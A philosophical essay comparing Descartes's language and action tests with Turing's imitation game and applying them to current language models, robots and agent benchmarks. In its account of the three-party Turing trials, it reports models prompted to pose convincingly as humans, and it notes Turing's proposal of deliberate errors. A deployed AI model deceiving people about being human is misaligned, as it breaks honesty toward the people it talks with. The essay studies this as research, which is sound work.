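Descartes wanted to expose machines, so failing the test matters most to him. Turing accepts that a machine might fail his game even though it does something that deserves to be called thinking, because what it does is very different from what people do. He calls this a strong objection, and answers only that we need not worry about it if some machine does play the game well. A person who tried to pass for a machine would also fail, because people do arithmetic slowly and inaccurately, and that would not show that people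 cannot calculate.

The human competitor makes Turing's game harder. A visitor to the house in Leiden may find the mechanical porter's answers sensible until a human porter answers the same questions beside it. Turing also mentions a version with no competitor, the oral examination or *viva voce*, which examiners use to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that judges have a comparison in mind even without a competitor present. Someone who is just chatting compares the machine with ordinary people, while an expert trying to catch it out compares it with an ideally intelligent person. Descartes's test is a *viva voce* that compares the machine with the dullest people, so a machine might pass his test but fail the expert's.

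The two tests would also give different results for a machine that answers every question sensibly and, when asked, truthfully says it is a machine. It would pass Descartes's test, which requires only that it respond to the meaning of what people say to it, but it would lose the imitation game.

Turing hid the players from the interrogator to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. This excludes Descartes's action test, although the questions can still cover almost any subject. In Turing's own examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that language is only the channel through which the interrogator probes many other abilities.

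### How much success would prove

Freire and colleagues deny that Turing made success in the game logically sufficient for thought, though philosophers have often taken him to mean that the right behaviour is enough. Abramson argues that Turing also required a thinking machine's behaviour to be unpredictable even to someone who has its program. In 1951 Turing wrote that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form its makers had already planned would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside. Block's lookup table would fail the unpredictability requirement, since anyone who had the table could read off the next reply. On Abramson's view, Turing treated success in the game as very good evidence of this unpredictability, much as Descartes treated conversation as very good evidence of a soul.

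In Descartes's case, "very good evidence" could mean two things. He may have thought that any particular thing that converses is almost certainly not a machine, which leaves room for a rare exception. Or he may have been almost certain of a general rule that nothing that converses is a machine, and then a single exception would refute him. If C means "converses", M means "is a machine" and □ means "it is nearly certain that", the two claims are

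- ∀x □(Cx → ¬Mx), for each thing taken singly;
- □ ∀x (Cx → ¬Mx), for the general rule.

Abramson prefers the general rule because a builder could copy a talking machine. If there were one such machine among a billion people, a stranger who talked would almost certainly be human, but if there were nine billion copies, about nine talkers in ten would be machines. Descartes therefore could not have dismissed a talking machine as a rare exception.

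Gunderson doubted that Descartes would have given in. In a passage that Abramson quotes, he guessed that Descartes would instead have said that a generous God had given the clever inventor an extra soul for the machine. Turing suggested almost the same thing when he answered the theological objection that God gives souls only to human beings. He replied that this limited God's power, and that people who built thinking machines would merely be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing had little respect for theological arguments, including his own, but this one would let a Cartesian accept a talking machine without giving up belief in the soul.

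### What Turing knew of Descartes

Turing does not mention Descartes in his 1950 article, but he had recently read a summary of Descartes's argument. It was in *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, a lecture that the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave at the Royal College of Surgeons of England on 9 June 1949. Jefferson thought the mind was physical but doubted that any computer could match the variety and complexity of the nervous system. He paraphrased the passage from the *Discourse* at length, including the machine that cries out when touched, the phrase "morally impossible" and both tests. Turing quoted another part of the lecture in his article, and *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography* (Garrison, Morton and Norman) describes the whole article as a response to it.

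Abramson examined Turing's advance copy of the lecture, which is now at King's College, Cambridge. It has two pencil lines in the margin, which the archive attributes to Turing. One is beside the passage Turing quoted. The other is beside the paragraph on Descartes, and is so heavy that it dented five pages.

This is strong evidence that Turing knew Descartes's argument and thought it worth marking, but much weaker evidence that he got his idea from it. In a 1948 report, a year before the lecture, he had already described an experiment in which a chess player tries to tell whether an unseen opponent is a person or a machine's program. Abramson concludes that Descartes at least helped Turing to clarify his test and at most gave him the whole idea. The 1948 experiment counts against the stronger claim. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, who cite Abramson, write that Descartes's test played an important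 role in the introduction of the game, but a pencil line is not enough to establish that. If the lecture did add something to Turing's idea, it was probably the use of conversation on any subject in place of chess.

### One mechanism, two jobs

Turing's best reply to Descartes came in 1936, thirteen years before the lecture, when he described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. A fixed table determines the machine's next step from its current state and the symbol it is reading. A machine with one table might add numbers and a machine with another might sort names, as Descartes would have expected. But a table is a finite list, so someone can write it on a tape. Turing designed a single machine, the universal machine, that carries out whatever table is written on its tape.

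1. It finds the line of the stored table that matches the other machine's present state and symbol.
2. On another part of the tape, it makes the change that the line prescribes.
3. It records the other machine's new state and starts again.

With a different table on the tape it does a different job, although its own mechanism is the same as before.

A much simpler device shows the principle. Its mechanism can check whether a square is blank, replace a letter with the next one in the alphabet, move one square to the right, add one to a counter, jump to a numbered instruction, and stop. Its tape carries the letters QNLD followed by a blank, and a card inside it carries these instructions:

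1. If the square is blank, stop.
2. Replace the letter with the next one in the alphabet.
3. Move one square to the right.
4. Go back to instruction 1.

The machine changes Q to R, moves along, changes N to O, and after four rounds reaches the blank and stops with ROME on the tape. It has deciphered a message in the simple code that Descartes used to explain moral certainty. Suppose someone restores the original letters and changes instruction 2 to "Add one to the counter". The machine then leaves the letters alone and stops with the counter at 4. It now measures the length of messages instead of deciphering them, though its physical parts are unchanged.

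Because of the last instruction, the same four lines on the card would work for a message of a million letters. Turing compares this to a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning. She could ask him each day, but it is easier to put up one notice in the hall.

This device is not universal, because no card could make it spell a word backwards. A digital computer has a richer set of basic operations and, with enough storage, can imitate any machine that moves in definite steps from one state to another.

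Descartes's premise was that a machine needs a particular disposition of its organs for each particular action. He could reply that a new card is a new disposition, which is true in a sense, but then machines have far more dispositions than he supposed. He should have counted the possible arrangements of the organs, not the organs themselves, and each extra two-way switch doubles the number of arrangements. The computer at Manchester in 1950 could store about 165,000 binary digits, so it had 2^165,000, or roughly 10^50,000, possible states. The machine is in only one state at a time, so these are not ready-made replies, but a shortage of organs is no longer a good reason to expect a machine to run out of things to do.

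Turing points out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that Babbage never completed, would have worked as a digital computer using only wheels and cards. Descartes therefore could not object that a computer needs something more than mechanism.

### Storage and relevance

A universal machine still needs someone to write out the procedure, whereas reason, as Descartes described it, lets people act sensibly even when nobody has written one. Turing's 1936 proof does not imply that a procedure for good judgement exists, or that anyone would know how to find it.

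Turing considered the objection in 1950 that no machine could have as much diversity of behaviour as a man, which is very close to Descartes's action test. He replied that this was "just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity". He expected about 10^9 binary digits to be enough for the imitation game, some 6,000 times what the Manchester machine could hold.

Wheeler, in *Plastic Machines*, thinks this reply overlooks the problem of deciding which facts are relevant. Suppose the porter in Leiden has a vast store of facts about rain, roads, Utrecht, its master's health and the price of herring. When the visitor asks whether to come on Thursday, the porter has to pick out the facts about rain and roads and ignore the price of herring. If it uses a rule to decide what is relevant, it needs another rule to decide which relevance rule applies, and so on without end. Philosophers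 call this the frame problem. More storage could make it worse, since the porter would have more facts to search.

Wheeler does not claim that the problem is insoluble. He describes a simulated robot, built by Anil Seth in 1998, that moves among power sources and traps. Several direct links from its sensors each produce a speed for the wheels, and the robot combines these speeds. It uses no rule to decide whether power or safety matters more at the moment, so the regress cannot start. But the robot faces only one kind of situation, and Wheeler thinks the hardest part is switching between kinds of situation.

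His regress is a serious problem for a machine that has to look up what is relevant. But it leaves open the possibility that a machine could learn from examples to respond to what matters, as people seem to do without consulting a rule.

### Sonnets and strawberries

Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the same is true of a man. He added that people avoid endless argument about this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

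He then imagined an examiner questioning the machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks why the poem mentions a summer's day rather than a winter's day. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss answers like these as an easy trick.

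Descartes would have agreed that we cannot look into other minds, and the exchange about Christmas is the kind of talk he thought no machine could produce. But he could believe in other people's minds without relying on conversation. He credited infants with minds because they have the same nature as adults, and he could have refused to credit a machine with one because it does not. Someone today could say that another person's brain is good evidence of consciousness, whatever the person says. Turing overlooks this sort of evidence in his reply. He admitted that consciousness is somewhat mysterious, but he thought he could answer his question without solving the mystery.

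Mays, an early critic, went further than Jefferson in *Can Machines Think* (1952). Mays argued that if a machine said it had toothache, we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside, and that we would hesitate to attribute conscious thought even to a parrot that argued like a man. Mays cites Descartes to support the point about the parrot, but Descartes dismissed parrots because they only repeat what they have learned, so a parrot that could argue would have passed his test.

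Turing also collected claims that no machine will ever be kind, use words properly, enjoy strawberries and cream, and so on. He thought that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. This explanation fits Descartes quite well, since the only machines he knew were clocks, mills and fountains. Descartes might have answered that he also had a theory of how matter acts, but that theory would have applied to Babbage's wheels too.

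### Average people and the dullest people

*Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that the imitation game tests for normal human behaviour, not for intelligence in the everyday sense. In support, it quotes a remark Turing reportedly made at Bell Laboratories in 1943, that he wanted only a mediocre brain, something like the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company's, not a powerful one. An interrogator could identify a machine that never made mistakes, so Turing proposed that it put plausible errors into its arithmetic. One of his sample answers gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621, which is 100 too low. He does not comment on the error, but it is probably deliberate.

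Judges' sense of what is normal also depends on where and when they live. Kabbach cites Robert French's view that only something that had experienced the world as we have could pass the test. By that standard, a highly intelligent foreigner might do worse than a less intelligent local. Kabbach thought large language models were unlikely to pass because their users want them to give correct answers, though he accepted that training them on human errors could change this. Rapaport cites a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen as one in which a model passed.

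Kabbach finds the same interest in ordinary people in Descartes's remark about the most dull-witted of men. But Descartes set a minimum standard rather than an average one. A machine that did sums instantly and discussed the weather better than any person would pass his test, but Turing's interrogator would probably identify it as a machine immediately.

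## Whether large language models pass the language test

Large language models are much like that machine. They can do arithmetic and make small talk with anyone, but they rarely sound like an ordinary person unless someone tells them to. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera think the models appear to arrange words so as to answer whatever people say, which Descartes called "not conceivable".

Whether large language models pass depends on what the test requires. It may require only fitting replies, or also a speaker who declares thoughts of its own, or, on Chomsky's reading, speech that is free from stimulus control. A model could meet one of these requirements and fail the others, and people who disagree about whether the models pass often disagree about which requirement matters.

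### How a model composes a reply

The mechanical porter in Leiden failed because the word "Thursday" triggered a stored sentence. A language model has no list of sentences to trigger. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that it is a network of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. Training sets the weights, which stay the same for every conversation.

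Suppose a large language model does the porter's job. It tells a visitor that the master will be back on Thursday if the roads are dry. The visitor replies that it has rained all week and asks whether it is still worth coming. The model splits the whole exchange into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's numbers with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones, so the numbers for "rained" can come to reflect the earlier condition about dry roads.

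The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. "Probably" might get a high probability and "herring" almost none. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token in a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but is unreliable in conversation. In post-training, developers use sample conversations and people's rankings of replies to improve its conversation.

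Millière and Buckner find that large language models are not literally lookup tables like Block's. The models memorise some passages word for word, but only a limited amount, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training material. They are also far smaller than such a table. A table covering only single remarks would need 10^20 replies, and even a model with a trillion (10^12) weights would have only one weight for every hundred million of those replies. It can reply to so many remarks because the same weights contribute to all its replies.

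### The three-party trials

The experiment that Rapaport cites as a success for the machine is a version of Turing's game with a human competitor. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, an online service that supplies paid participants. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both tried to seem human, and after at most five minutes the interrogator had to decide which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and a typical game had only eight messages.

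Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them useful background such as recent news. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could catch a weak machine.

The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. An interrogator who guessed would do so half the time.

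| Machine | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | |

Turing had predicted that interrogators would identify the players correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona were right 27 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Jones and Bergen ran the fifteen-minute games later, with 205 new participants, to find out whether five minutes had been too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Each conversation now had about 22 messages, and interrogators still could not reliably pick out the person.

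The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, although it only told the model whom to sound like and did not help it understand what people said. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it can answer many questions that ELIZA can only deflect. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness to be human was that the witness did not know something.

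Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a person. Real people don't always match that idea. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which interrogators spoke to one witness at a time and judged human witnesses to be human only 66 per cent of the time.

A low score in the imitation game is weak evidence that a model would fail Descartes's test, since he did not ask the machine to hide what it was. A high score is better evidence that it would pass, because a machine that kept missing the point would have trouble seeming human for fifteen minutes beside a real person, and ELIZA could not do so.

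*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, a language the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three judges remained undecided. The model met the researchers' preset criterion for passing, but with so few games, judges who were normally right three times in five could easily have produced the same result. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges listened to spoken dialogues between a person and a machine and classified 84 per cent of them correctly. However, a judge may recognise a machine by its voice, and Descartes's test does not require a voice.

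### Wrong answers and answers that miss the point

Language models are notorious for stating falsehoods with confidence. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, runs a quiz called AA-Omniscience in which a model may decline to answer. In October 2026, the firm made the quiz harder by removing questions that were public or had become too easy. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In an earlier ranking, even the most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered only 67 per cent of the questions correctly.

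Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it does not know. This rate is a poor guide to how capable a model is, because a machine that answered every question with "I don't know" would score zero, the best possible rate. The lowest rate on the firm's evaluations page, 1 per cent, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

A model that guesses can still meet the standard of the dullest human being. Someone who is asked when an obscure treaty was signed and says "1720" is probably wrong, but has understood that the question calls for a year. The porter's reply to the visitor's question about the rain, "On Thursday, if the roads are dry", may have been true, but it did not answer the question. Descartes's test is whether replies fit what was said, and he lets madmen pass it, so he can hardly have required the replies to be true.

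Two other weaknesses are more relevant. Millière and Buckner report that superficial changes in the wording or structure of a task can make a model's performance collapse. If a model answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when it is reworded with the same meaning, something besides the meaning affects its reply. Freire and colleagues note that accuracy can decline over long conversations, which matters because Descartes set no time limit. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest testing for an hour or several hours, and using experts as interrogators.

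These failures would count heavily against a model if they happened in ordinary talk about rain and visits. But many of the tasks that expose them are far too hard for the dullest people, who also have trouble with unfamiliar wording and lose track of long conversations. Descartes set a low standard, and the better models meet it in ordinary conversations of moderate length. There is less evidence that they meet it in conversations that last for hours.

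### Whether the models mean what they say

The Turing trials are poor evidence that a machine can declare its thoughts, because GPT-4.5 was following a prompt when it presented itself as a young introvert. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Cordemoy thought deceit could be a sign of a mind, but only if the speaker deceives on his own account, and here the experimenters had written the persona.

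Carchidi argues that the models do not declare thoughts in any setting. He calls speech weakly unbounded if there is no limit to the combinations of words it can contain, and he accepts that the models plausibly achieve this. Speech is strongly unbounded only if it is also a general means of thought and self-expression. He doubts that the models have reached this, partly because they cannot distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely unlikely ones. He also points out that models of the GPT-2 type can learn artificial languages with rules unlike those of any human language, although they learn them less efficiently than natural ones.

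Evidence of this kind can show that a model differs from a human speaker, but a speaker could differ from us in this way and still have thoughts. Block's Martians might learn languages that no child could. Some of the evidence has also changed. In one standard test, a model must continue the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner report that current models generally respond to the structure of the sentence in such cases. Models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were adjacent could still make them agree when many words came between them.

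Carchidi also denies that a chatbot's replies are appropriate in Chomsky's sense. He calls them only functionally appropriate because they serve a goal that someone else has set. Developers use people's ratings to train the chatbot to be useful and inoffensive. But knowing that training shaped a reply does not settle whether anyone means anything by it. A hotel receptionist also learns to say what guests and managers approve of, and when she tells a guest that the last train has gone, her reply is still appropriate and she means it.

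Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog*. They argue in three steps that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

1. They begin with everyday observations. For example, ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it.
2. They connect these observations to other mental states. Answering a question involves knowing something, knowing involves believing, and acting involves intending.
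3. They conclude that ChatGPT has the whole network of such states, including beliefs, desires and intentions.

Much of the book defends this argument against people who say the models lack something necessary, such as a body, a concept of truth or the capacity for pleasure. Cappelen and Dever also identify two mistakes in popular arguments against the models. One is to infer from "it predicts text" that it "just" predicts text. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Millière and Buckner call a similar mistake the redescription fallacy. Pretraining shaped the network to predict the next token, but that doesn't fully describe what the trained network does. The other mistake is to treat bad performance as proof that there is no mind. Children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

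Both criticisms are sound, but they only remove reasons for denying that the models have thoughts. The positive argument depends on what "answers" means in its first step. In a weak sense, a satnav answers the question of how to get to Utrecht, and we don't infer that it believes anything. If answering requires understanding the question and intending to reply, then belief does follow, but a sceptic will not accept that ChatGPT answers questions in this sense. Cappelen and Dever think we can simply observe that it does, much as we observe it in people.

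Descartes's example of a machine that cries out when touched shows how such observations can mislead, since a bystander might take the cry for a complaint. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the impression would not survive a longer conversation. Freire and colleagues report that Cappelen and Dever make this point about ELIZA, whose apparent agency soon disappears, unlike that of newer models. Freire and colleagues answer that a more consistent performance might only strengthen the illusion. They call the tendency to perceive a mind behind humanlike language "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

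They are right that a convincing impression can be false. But the comparison with clouds is not quite fair, because a face in a cloud does not respond to questions. An observer can keep questioning a model, which is a stronger test than any Cordemoy could apply to an echo.

### Prompts and stimulus control

Carchidi's third argument is that stimuli control the models. A model produces a likely continuation of its input. It does not decide to stay silent, change the way it generates words or start a conversation, unless someone has instructed it to. The program may pick among likely tokens at random, but Carchidi correctly points out that randomness is not freedom. He says that people are inclined to speak in certain ways, whereas models are impelled. He also denies that a machine that passed Turing's test would pass Descartes's, because the machine in Turing's game has no choice about taking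 part.

Chomsky's argument against Skinner needed much less freedom than this, only that a painting alone not determine what a viewer says about it. A language model meets that standard, since the word "Thursday" in a question does not determine its reply. The reply depends on the whole exchange and on an enormous number of weights, so someone who knew only the last question could not predict it.

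Carchidi requires speech to be uncaused, and a model's words have causes. But nobody can show that human words lack causes, as the example of the speaker who mentions elephants illustrates. We know more about what produces a model's reply than about what produces a person's, which can make the person seem freer than she is.

His point about starting conversations is easier to check, and it was largely true of the chatbots of 2024. It is a fact about how companies set them up. A court witness who speaks only when a lawyer questions her still speaks her own mind, and a reminder service that sends a message every morning starts conversations without having one. (Systems that work for long periods on their own belong with Descartes's action test.)

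Carchidi accepts that a silicon machine might be able to speak creatively, but he says that looking for this ability in a machine that people build, prompt and correct is nearly self-defeating. If he is right, the problem is with using creative speech as a test. Descartes asked observers to judge a stranger by what it said, and his test does not exclude a speaker just because someone built it or asked it a question.

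### The *Nature* comment and its critics

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current models already have human-level intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing trials.) They did not rely on a single decisive test. According to Johnson, who writes for their university, they described three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

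- adequate conversation and basic literacy, which they call the Turing-test level;
- expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and problem solving at doctoral level in several fields;
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs of a kind that few people ever make.

They thought that frontier models had reached the first two tiers, and that nobody should demand the third, because hardly any human reaches it. This resembles Descartes's appeal to the dullest people, since a standard for having a human mind cannot exclude most of humanity.

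Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that the comment mistakes good performance for intelligence. They cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the input described the matter as uncertain. The result supports their view that similar answers can come from different processes, which Newman illustrated with two causes for the same fall of dominoes.

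That view is correct, but it doesn't show that only one of the processes is intelligent. The experiment reveals overconfidence, a particular weakness in judgement that many people share.

In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci calls the comparison between people and models a "fictitious symmetry", repeating an argument he had made in a letter to *Nature*. He argues that we took the concept of intelligence from human beings, whose minds we do not fully understand, whereas engineers designed the models and know the principles by which they work. This overstates what the engineers know. They chose how to train the network but not what each weight would do, and researchers are still working out how trained models produce their answers.

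A reader's comment on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* makes a better case for treating people and models differently. In a grocery, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If a shopper learned that many people had been making imitation fruit, and that the apple in hand might be imitation, a quick look would no longer be enough, because the same appearance would be weaker evidence. Similarly, it need not be prejudice to infer a mind from a person's conversation but hesitate to infer one from a machine's.

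### Borrowed speech

Developers train a model on text that people wrote, so perhaps the intelligence in its replies belongs to those people. Another reader of Leiter Reports makes almost the same point, saying that the software only aggregates what intelligent people have produced.

The simplest objection is that the models only repeat words, as parrots do. Cordemoy wrote that to speak is not to repeat the same words, and by that measure the models do speak, because most of what they say in a particular conversation is new. A more careful objection is that they interpolate, meaning that they handle new cases only when these resemble cases in the training text. Millière and Buckner take this seriously, since it would explain why small changes to a task can cause failure. But it is hard to say what counts as similar enough. As another comment on Leiter Reports explains, a text has so many features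 that almost every new input differs from all the training examples in some respect.

Invented languages can help test whether a model is only retrieving remembered sentences, because it can't have seen sentences in them before. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports tasks in strings that look like "px-mqi-Mary". One translation task was scored by a measure of similarity on which random strings had a median of 0. The models' median scores were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for OLMo. These scores are well short of perfect, but the models were clearly not retrieving remembered sentences. The result bears on Cordemoy's view that it takes reason to give words an unusual meaning by agreement and then use them that way.

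The people who wrote a model's training text supplied words and examples, but they never heard the visitor's question, so something in the machine has to apply these to it. Someone could compare the writers to millions of hidden servants, like the one who presumably spoke for the wooden hermit at Hesdin, but that servant heard each question and worked out the reply. Children also get their words and examples from other people, although a model needs far more of them than any child hears.

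The objection therefore weakens the inference from fitting replies to a mind, though it does not show that the replies fail to fit. Human writing is full of remarks about love, pain and the feel of the wind, and a network trained to continue such writing will produce similar remarks whether or not it feels anything. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify a machine, and they suggest that the training text makes such answers easy to imitate. Descartes believed that only thought could explain apt speech, but training on the speech of thinking people may also explain it.

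### What Descartes would have to give up

If the models respond to the meaning of what people say about as well as the dullest human being does, the following claims cannot all be true.

1. No machine can answer the meaning of whatever people say in its presence.
2. Language models are machines.
3. Language models can do this.

A Cartesian could reject the second claim by saying, as Gunderson's imagined Descartes does, that God has given the models souls. Someone who rejects the third must either find ordinary conversations in which the models do worse than dull people or require more than fitting replies. A critic who requires speakers to mean their words can still say that the models fail, but needs evidence other than the conversation. The simplest course is to reject the first claim and accept that Descartes's prediction about what machines could do was false.

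This leaves open whether anything that converses must have reason. If it must, then reason can be mechanical, as La Mettrie believed, and Descartes was wrong to think it needed an immaterial soul. This would not show that the models feel anything, since someone who accepts that reason can be mechanical need not accept Descartes's link between reason and feeling.

If something that lacks reason can converse, then passing the language test never proved the presence of a mind, which is consistent with Newman's reading. Talking would still be good evidence of a mind in a human being, or in an ape that had not learned from trillions of words, but weaker evidence in a machine trained to imitate human conversation.

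More conversation is unlikely to decide between these two conclusions, because we would expect the same replies under either one. Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model, which Descartes's observer could not do. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states. The model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it had been using that information to choose its words. This is evidence of a grammatical ability with a known mechanism. Evidence that a model believes what it says would have to be much more elaborate, and philosophers do not yet agree on what would count as such evidence.

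## Whether AI systems pass the action test

Conversation alone cannot settle whether a language model has a mind, but Descartes also proposed a test based on action. He predicted that machines would do some things better than humans and others badly, which would show that they lacked understanding.

The prediction describes AI in late 2026 quite well. Researchers call the abilities of current systems "jagged", meaning far above ours at some tasks and far below at others. Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and thought it almost matched most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). It still fell well behind people in important areas, though no longer through simple errors. It is less clear that Descartes was right about what such a pattern shows.

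### The length of task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. An agent is a model that can use tools and work through many steps by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

1. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task. The average time of their successful attempts becomes the task's length.
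2. An agent attempts each task, normally six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The length at which that chance is one half is the agent's 50% time horizon.

If t is the length of a task and h is the horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how steeply the chance falls. If β is 1, the agent has a three-in-four chance at a task a third as long as its horizon, and a one-in-four chance at a task three times as long.

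In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The hours refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster.

Long tasks partly test what Descartes cared about, the ability to handle circumstances nobody foresaw. When someone debugs a complicated program, each repair may expose a new fault, and nobody could have listed all the faults beforehand. But most of METR's tasks belong to software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they come with full instructions and a clear criterion of success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other activities, including driving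 and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. A 27-hour horizon therefore shows great ability in a few fields, but it doesn't show an ability to act well in every situation.

AI systems perform unevenly even within one field. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similarly uneven results in the company's own research. Its agents handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026) but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model.

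The research group Epoch AI found that AI models did better at games than at office work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models won over 90 per cent of their runs at the basic level of Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game that they had struggled to beat six months earlier. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, and the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November and found that none met the standard for an employee.

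### Playing the piano and loading the dishwasher

The contrast is sharper when a language model controls a body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a trial in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details, such as a new melody or chess puzzle.

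OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra always succeeded at playing the melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought, but it succeeded in only 31 of the 70 episodes of the other seven tasks. In 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. This pattern of abilities is unlike that of people, who can often load a dishwasher without being able to play a tune.

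Tests on physical robots also show large gaps. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes a test in which models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for its predecessor two months earlier. It was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

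### Special parts and general ones

Some robots closely fit Descartes's account of machines. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of hard household tasks, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, explains how robots learn them. A person first operates the robot by remote control, repeating one task hundreds of times. Engineers then train a model on those demonstrations, after which the robot can do that task. This training gives the robot something close to what Descartes described as a particular disposition for a particular action.

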